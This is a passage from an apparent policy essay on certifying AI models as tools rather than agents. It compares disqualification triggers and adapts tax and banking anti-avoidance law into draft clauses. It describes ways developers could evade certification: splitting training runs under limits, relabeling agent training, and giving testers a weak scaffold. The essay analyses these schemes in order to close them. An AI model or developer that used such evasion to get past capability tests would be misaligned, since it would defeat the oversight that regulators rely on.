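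A trigger based on what a company does might work better than one based on size. For example, the duty to declare could apply to any company that trains a general-purpose model and also builds or buys environments. This would cover small companies but not most businesses that fine-tune a chatbot on their own documents.

### The fictional developer under each trigger

The table applies one simple version of each trigger to the gaps from the earlier sections. The method trigger is the fictional rule in its original wording. The computation trigger is 1e25 FLOP, summed over the model's lineage. For the ability trigger, the authority tests each system at certification and every six months afterward. The developer trigger applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the fictional developer's revenue is $800 million. In every row, the resulting system is a capable agent.

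| What happened | Method | Computation | Ability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled: DPO on agent transcripts | Disputed, because DPO may not be reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split: twelve runs before certification | Yes, because the rule has no minimum | No; the total is 4.08e24 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Trained later: reinforcement learning after certification | No, because the rule covers only past training | No | At the next test | Yes |
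| Merged: a small company combines three narrow agents | No, because it trained nothing | No | Yes, if the authority tests the merged system | No |
| Bought in: imitation of a vendor's transcripts | No, because imitation is not reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning in use: live training on tool sessions | No, because the training comes after certification | Not for about four years | At the next test | Yes |

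The last computation figure assumes that the developer trains at about 1.7e24 FLOP a year, the rate estimated earlier for Composer. A "yes" in the developer column means only that the company has duties, and a "yes" in the ability column assumes that the tests are good enough.

The method column looks poor because the fictional rule is poorly worded. The wider wording, lineage records and a duty to update could change every answer in that column to "yes". But those answers would depend on developers being honest and knowing what their suppliers did, whereas an ability test can detect an agent even if everyone who signed the declaration was lying or mistaken.

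The ability trigger applies only once there is a model to test. By then, thieves could have copied the weights and the developer could have used the model internally. The table doesn't include either risk. Testing early versions during training would help. For instance, METR's November 2026 summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 reports observations that METR made in September on an early version. That was before release, but much later than a decision about which training to permit would be made.

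An ability trigger could also penalize developers that never trained an agent. A text-only reasoning model might work well in a strong scaffold, although such transfer seems weak. Its developer would then lose the certificate despite following every rule about training. Even a model that Aguirre would count as a tool might fail, because an ability test has to put it in a scaffold to see what it could do. With a low limit, few of today's strong general-purpose models would qualify. The method trigger would also exclude the many that have had agent training, but an honest developer could avoid that trigger by training differently.

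### Combining triggers

A legislature could disqualify a model that meets either the method or the ability trigger, or only one that meets both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that declarations fail to reveal 40 percent of agents and tests miss 20 percent. Suppose also that the method trigger wrongly disqualifies 10 percent of harmless models and the tests 15 percent. If the errors are independent:

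| Rule | Agents missed | Harmless models disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Method only | 40% | 10% |
| Ability only | 20% | 15% |
| Either one disqualifies | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5% |
| Both needed to disqualify | 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52% | 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5% |

The errors probably aren't independent, because a developer that hides agent training also has a reason to give testers a weak scaffold. The "either" rule would then miss more than 8 percent. Requiring both would be a poor choice for a rule against agents, because a developer could escape by defeating the weaker check.

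The "either" rule can be made fairer by separating the model's classification from the developer's guilt:

No one may offer a model as a tool if anyone has given it agent training, or if it exceeds the permitted level in the authority's agent tests. Filing a declaration that the developer knows, or should know, to be false or incomplete is an offence, but exceeding the permitted level is not.

An honest developer whose reasoning model did too well in the tests would lose the certificate but face no penalty, and could apply to offer the model under the rules for agents. The result would still prompt an inquiry, because unexpected agent ability may indicate undeclared training. A developer whose model had a small amount of agent training but performed badly in the tests might reasonably ask for an exception, but granting one would be risky if the weights were public.

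Computation and company size are more useful for deciding which models to test fully. An authority can't run full tests on every model, as METR needs at least one to two weeks for each of its evaluations. It could fully test models from large developers and those trained with a lot of computation, and give the rest a short test in one strong scaffold. It should also fully test a random selection of small models, and any small model whose developer has bought environments. Otherwise, a company planning to sell an agent as a tool could avoid the full test by keeping its model just below the thresholds.

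## What can tax and financial law contribute?

Taxpayers and bank customers have long arranged their affairs to stay just below legal thresholds, as a company does when it keeps its model just below a testing threshold. Courts and legislatures have responded with rules for looking past the form of an arrangement, treating related steps as one, and penalizing people who deliberately stay under a reporting limit. A tool-only rule could borrow from all of these, but mainly as a backstop. Most of them require proof of a plan, and a model's capability doesn't depend on whether its developer planned to split the training into several runs.

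### Substance over form

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the shares to Averill, which issued all its own stock to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, on which she would have paid much less tax.

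The tax code allowed shareholders to receive stock tax-free in a "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer of assets between companies under the same control. Gregory's plan met this definition, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled that her transfer was not "the thing which the statute intended". Justice Sutherland accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that wanting to save tax wouldn't disqualify a genuine reorganization. But Congress had written the exemption for companies that were reorganizing a business, and Averill, the company that received the assets, never had one.

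Suppose a tool-only law exempts preference optimization, and a developer runs DPO on transcripts of a model doing office work. DPO fits the exemption's wording. A court that followed *Gregory* would consider why the legislature exempted preference optimization. If the reason was to let developers improve chat answers, training on the transcripts falls outside the exemption, whatever the developer's motive. A court can reason this way only if it can tell what the exemption is for, so drafters should state each exemption's purpose in the law.

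### Three tests for joining steps

The step transaction doctrine, which also goes back to Supreme Court decisions of the 1930s, allows a court to treat several steps as one. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's picture of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore the stops. Courts use three tests, which Golding Lawyers' *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained* also sets out:

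- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the first step, it was already legally committed to the later ones.
- **End result:** the taxpayer planned the steps from the outset as parts of a route to one outcome.
- **Interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

Most courts have found it too rigid to require a binding commitment, according to California Tax Lawyer (2002). Courts and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also consider the time between the steps, according to Wood LLP.

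The government can lose even when the steps look connected. An Iowa family company sold 2,581 acres in New Mexico to a conservation charity in three parcels, one a year, for less than market value, and its shareholders claimed charitable deductions. The IRS argued that the sales were really one contract. The Tax Court disagreed in 2010, according to GiftLaw's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, because the charity had bought only options and could stop after any parcel. The charity had bought options because it depended on money from Congress that might not come. The company had insisted that the first parcel lie at the edge of the property, so that it would keep the interior if the charity stopped buying.

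Intentions matter too, and a court usually has to infer them from documents. In May 1975 Jack Penrod and his relatives exchanged their McDonald's restaurants for McDonald's stock, and by the following January they had sold 90 percent of it. They could defer tax on the exchange only if the sale hadn't been part of the plan. In *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm*, Judge Simpson (1987) found that it hadn't been. McDonald's was the party that wanted to pay in stock, and an October letter to Penrod's bank indicated that he still planned to keep about $2 million worth as collateral for a loan. But Penrod had also incorporated a rival fast-food chain the day after the exchange, and he needed money for it.

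### The twelve runs under each test

The developer in the earlier example trained its model as an agent in twelve runs of 9e22 FLOP, each just under the draft treaty's limit for a single post-training run. The example leaves out facts that a court would need to decide whether to treat the twelve runs as one.

| Version | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan and budget for all twelve runs, which the developer can cancel at any time | Not met | Met | Doubtful, because the model is usable after every run |
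| The same plan, plus a signed contract to deliver the model after the twelfth run | Met | Met | Probably met, if the customer will accept nothing less |
| The developer decides on each run after hearing from customers | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Interdependence is doubtful in the first version. The twelfth run needs the eleven before it, but the test is whether the first run would have been pointless without the rest. The training code could show whether it would have been. Developers usually make weight updates smaller as training goes on. If the developer set one such schedule across all twelve runs, stopping after the fourth would leave a half-trained model, and the runs would look like parts of a whole. Under the draft treaty, the authority would receive that code with every report.

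None of the tests treats the runs in the last version as one. That is fair to the developer, but the finished model could be identical to the one in the first version. This is acceptable in tax law, where the aim is to prevent benefits that the legislature didn't mean to give, but a safety rule has to address the agent itself, however it was produced. Adding up the computation or the agent stages in a lineage, as proposed earlier, would cover all three versions without the need to investigate the developer's plans.

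The step doctrine is more useful for connections that a running total can't show. For example, a developer might apply for a certificate in March because it has already arranged for someone else to train the model in April.

### The economic substance statute

In 2010 Congress wrote a related court doctrine into the tax code. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) quotes the text. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction keeps its tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

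The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction. Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* describes the 40 percent penalty as strict liability, so a sincere belief that the scheme was legal is no defence. On $100 million of unpaid tax, disclosure would save a company $20 million. A tool-only rule could create the same incentive by setting a much lower fine for a developer that describes a doubtful arrangement in its declaration.

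The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) shows how the statute works against a company that has followed the letter of every rule. A new tax on foreign subsidiaries applied only if the subsidiary had an actual American shareholder on the last day of the year. Liberty Global, an American company with a British parent, used this gap in a four-step plan that it carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, the American side sold the subsidiary to the British parent, three days before the end of the year. The timing kept the earnings out of the new tax, and the earnings allowed the company to deduct its whole $2.4 billion gain on the sale. Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

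On appeal, the government didn't dispute that the steps complied mechanically with the code. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps changed nothing of economic importance and had no substantial purpose except tax. It argued that the doctrine didn't apply to them because they were ordinary business transactions, such as choosing a company's legal form. The court treated the four steps as one transaction, since the statute's definition of a transaction includes a series, and refused the refund. It reasoned that tax lawyers would otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps.

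The case is also a good argument for having a general rule alongside specific ones. The Treasury had tried to close this gap with a regulation in 2019, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped public comment, and the case was decided under the older, broader doctrine.

The statute needs some adjustment before it can apply to training. Liberty Global's first three steps had no economic substance, whereas every stage of agent training changes the weights and so has some kind of substance. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, argues that the choice of which transaction to test can decide a case. For training, the authority should test the division into stages rather than the stages themselves. If twelve runs followed one another without a pause, using the same tasks and code, dividing them changed only the reports. If the developer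 stopped for two weeks after the fifth run to replace a faulty environment, the division at that point had a technical reason.

### The British double reasonableness test

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in force since July 2013, is deliberately narrower. It applies only to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and are abusive, meaning that they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still accept it if other people could reasonably think otherwise. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. If the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has accepted a practice before, that counts in the taxpayer's favour.

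HMRC has to prove abuse. It must also put the arrangement to an independent advisory panel before it can act, and a court must take the panel's opinion into account. The panel has sided with HMRC in most of its published opinions. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses has also faced a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage.

This test would suit disputes about training, because engineers often disagree in good faith. In the earlier example of a model that searched the web during preference optimization, the developer's and the inspector's readings were both reasonable, so the label would not be abusive. Twelve consecutive runs, each 10 percent under a limit and with no technical reason for the breaks, would be much harder to defend. A panel of engineers could give opinions on such cases faster than a court, and publishing them would show developers which practices count as abusive.

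A narrow test lets clever but arguable schemes through, and the legislature would have to deal with those by changing the specific rules.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank must add together all the cash transactions it knows a customer made on the same business day, whatever the customer's reasons for making them separately. Structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid such a report, has been a crime since 1986.

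Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments over $10,000, so he went to local banks and bought cashier's checks, each for less than that amount. A jury convicted him of structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid such reports. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. Congress removed that requirement for structuring within the year.

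A drafter can avoid the same problem by making it an offence to divide or rearrange training in order to avoid a declaration or limit, and by stating that the developer need not have known that this was an offence.

The IRS later enforced the rules against structuring too broadly, however. It seized money from shops and restaurants because of their pattern of deposits, although some had ordinary reasons for it, such as insurance that covered only a limited amount of cash on the premises. A 2017 review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine in ten of the investigations it sampled involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it treated every training run just below a limit as an offence, because developers will naturally plan their work around a limit that would otherwise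 delay them.

Writers on AI seem to have borrowed more from banking than from tax. Seferis and Fist took the term "compute structuring" from banking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites anti-money-laundering standards as a precedent for giving cloud companies similar duties. The companies would verify their customers' identities, keep records of their use, check certain claims about that use and, if necessary, refuse service. An AI company that owns its data centres shouldn't escape these duties by classing its own work as internal use.

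Seferis and Fist expect cloud companies to be able to recognize large training jobs, and so do Heim and colleagues. But a cloud company can't check what kind of data a customer trains on without access to the customer's code and data. It is like a bank that can count the cash but doesn't know what the cash is for. Evidence that a stage was agentic, or that the developer split it on purpose, would have to come from elsewhere.

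### Reporting arrangements in advance

Since 2004, anyone in the United Kingdom who promotes a tax scheme with certain features, called hallmarks, has had to describe it to HMRC within days of offering it. Hallmarks include a promoter's wish to keep the scheme secret from competitors and a fee that depends on the tax saved. Clients put the scheme's reference number on their tax returns. The United States and the European Union have similar rules. Reporting gives the tax authority an early description of the scheme and a list of its users, and is not an admission that the scheme is illegal.

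A tool-only rule could require developers and suppliers to report any arrangement with one of these features:

- Two or more runs in the same lineage, each within 20 percent of a limit.
- Agent training of a certified model within a year of certification, by anyone who has a contract with the developer.
- A supplier's contract that makes payment depend on certification.
- A contract that forbids a supplier to tell the authority about its work.

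The twelve-run developer would have to report after its second run. This would help where no single document reveals the pattern, and the authority wouldn't have to prove a purpose. But hallmarks lead cautious companies to file unnecessary reports, and they go out of date as soon as people plan around them. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality also limits the method. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement that lawyers who relied on this duty tell other advisers that those advisers had to report a scheme.

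### Half-truths and omissions

A declaration can also mislead without any unusual arrangement behind it. American securities law distinguishes a half-truth, a true statement that misleads by leaving something out, from a pure omission, where the company doesn't address the subject at all.

The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that would cut demand for such oil from 2020, and Macquarie's public filings didn't discuss it. When the company announced in 2018 that its storage business had shrunk, its shares fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that securities rules required Macquarie to disclose known trends, and that its silence was therefore fraud. The court unanimously held that the anti-fraud rule Moab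 relied on covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even if another rule required the company to speak. In the court's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't mention it, and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert.

Suppose the fictional developer describes a stage in which the model operated a web browser as "preference optimization, using people's judgements of competing answers". That is a half-truth, because it leaves out the browser use. If the developer instead describes three stages accurately and doesn't mention a fourth, it could argue that this is a pure omission, which a law that forbade only misleading statements might not cover.

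There are two simple repairs. One is to copy Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable if the document they file before selling shares omits a material fact "required to be stated" there. Investors need not identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The other is to end the form with a signed sentence such as "This list includes every stage of training," which would be false if any stage were missing.

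The European Commission's power to reverse a decision that a model poses no systemic risk, described earlier, is a milder tool. The Commission's guidelines allow a reversal if information is "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading", and any one of these is enough. A provider can therefore lose its exemption even if its information is accurate, and without proof that anyone meant to deceive. The same low standard of proof would suit tool certificates, because losing one is less serious than a fine. Since even a hundred transcripts can matter, as they did in the Kimi-Dev experiment, a tool-only rule should specify that leaving out any agent training makes a declaration substantially incomplete.

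### An illustrative clause

A drafter could combine these ideas in a few sentences:

1. The authority may treat separate steps as one if the developer or its affiliates planned them together. Steps include training, merging, transfers between companies and applications for certificates.
2. If a certified model receives agent training within twelve months of certification, from the developer, an affiliate or anyone acting on their orders, the authority shall presume that the developer planned both together unless the developer shows otherwise.
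3. The authority may disregard any division, delay, transfer or label that has no substantial purpose except to avoid a duty or limit.
4. A declaration is incomplete if it omits a fact that this law requires, or a fact needed to keep its statements from misleading.

"Planned" should mean a decision with a budget, an order or a contract behind it. Many developers vaguely hope to build an agent one day, and that hope shouldn't count as a plan.

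An abusive arrangement modelled on Gregory's could run as follows. In January the developer decides to have its model certified and then trained as an agent. It buys environments in February and receives the certificate in March, after truthfully declaring "Agent training: none". In April a newly formed company trains the model in those environments, and in May it returns the weights and dissolves.

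The presumption in the second sentence applies, and the February purchases make it very hard to rebut. The authority can then treat the application and the training as one step, so the answer "none" is no longer accurate. It can disregard the new company, which, like Averill, had no business of its own. The declaration was also incomplete, because it omitted a plan that made the developer's answer misleading. If the certificate covered only exact weights, the new version would not have been certified in any case. The clause adds a consequence for the developer, which could otherwise do the same with its next model.

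In an ordinary arrangement, the developer receives its certificate in March and has no plans for an agent. In August a hospital group asks for a version that can fill in admission forms. A Canadian subsidiary with spare chips trains that version in October, pausing for two weeks because an environment was scoring answers wrongly. The developer declares the new version and offers it under the rules for agents.

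Only seven months have passed, so the presumption applies in this case too. The developer can rebut it with the hospital's letter from August and its own orders for environments from September. The subsidiary and the two-week break both had ordinary reasons. The March certificate stays valid for the old version. This is the right outcome, but it depends on the developer producing dated records, and a small company with poor records might be unable to do so. The authority could help by accepting evidence from others, such as the hospital or the seller of the environments.

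### How well such rules work

There is little direct evidence of how well anti-avoidance rules work, because nobody can observe the schemes that a rule prevented. HMRC estimates that the United Kingdom loses much less tax to avoidance than it did in the mid-2000s. But the country introduced scheme reporting, the anti-abuse rule, new penalties and earlier payment of disputed tax during that time, so it is hard to attribute the fall to any one of them. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found in 2012 that reporting had helped the government to close loopholes. It also found about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes, and early reports are of limited use to an authority that lacks the staff to pursue them.

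According to Crowe, the IRS appears to have used the US economic substance statute more since 2022, when it stopped requiring an executive's approval for each use. A director at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation told Bloomberg Tax that he expected the agency to become more aggressive after the Liberty Global ruling (*Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine*, 2026). This is evidence that officials find the statute useful, but it doesn't show whether companies avoid less tax because of it.

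### Objections

Critics find these rules too vague to plan around. National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* calls the IRS's method an "I know it when I see it" approach. The complaint has some merit, because the 2010 statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant". Within months, lawyers were asking for guidance on that word in a submission that Tax Notes (2011) published, and they wanted the IRS to name broad categories of safe transactions. Fifteen years later, the courts still disagree. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* contrasts the Liberty Global ruling with a unanimous Tax Court decision of November 2025, which requires a separate finding of relevance before the two-part test. Three judges objected that the Liberty Global ruling left too much to courts and the government when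 the Tenth Circuit refused a rehearing in its August 2026 order, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*.

An AI authority can reduce the uncertainty with the worked examples and advance rulings proposed earlier. These should cover safe arrangements, such as resuming a run after a chip failure. Some vagueness would remain, but it is more acceptable if the general clause decides only whether a model keeps its certificate, while fines and criminal charges depend on precise rules.

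Purpose is also hard to prove. Federico and Marshall (2026), in *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win*, point out that Liberty Global conceded facts that taxpayers in other recent cases had not. Few companies will concede as much again. Davis Polk already advises clients to keep evidence from the time of a transaction that they had non-tax reasons for it, and cites a Michigan court that called the purpose test "not a demanding standard" for the taxpayer. AI developers would learn to document their reasons in the same way. The clause therefore relies on a presumption and on dated orders, which are harder to create after the fact than a statement of reasons.

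Courts are also slow. More than seven years passed between Liberty Global's four steps and the appeal ruling, and a language model would be long obsolete by then. But the delay did the Treasury little harm, because the company had paid the disputed tax and was suing for a refund. A tool-only rule could work the same way, with the authority suspending the certificate while the developer appeals. Suspension would hurt a developer that turned out to be right, so the panel of engineers should have to give its opinion within a few weeks.

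The doctrines are much weaker between states. General treaty law requires states to perform their agreements in good faith and to interpret them in light of their purpose, which leaves room for an argument like the one in *Gregory*. But no court can hear that argument unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a government accused of splitting its own training runs could refuse to accept it.

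Tax treaties offer a partial solution. Many of them now deny their benefits to a company if getting those benefits was one of the principal purposes of its arrangement. Each country's tax authority and courts apply this test to private companies, so the two governments don't have to accuse each other. An AI treaty could require every member state to enact the same kind of anti-avoidance clause for developers in its territory. The clause would work against a company that moved its agent training between member states, but not against a member state that ran the training itself or chose not to investigate its developers.
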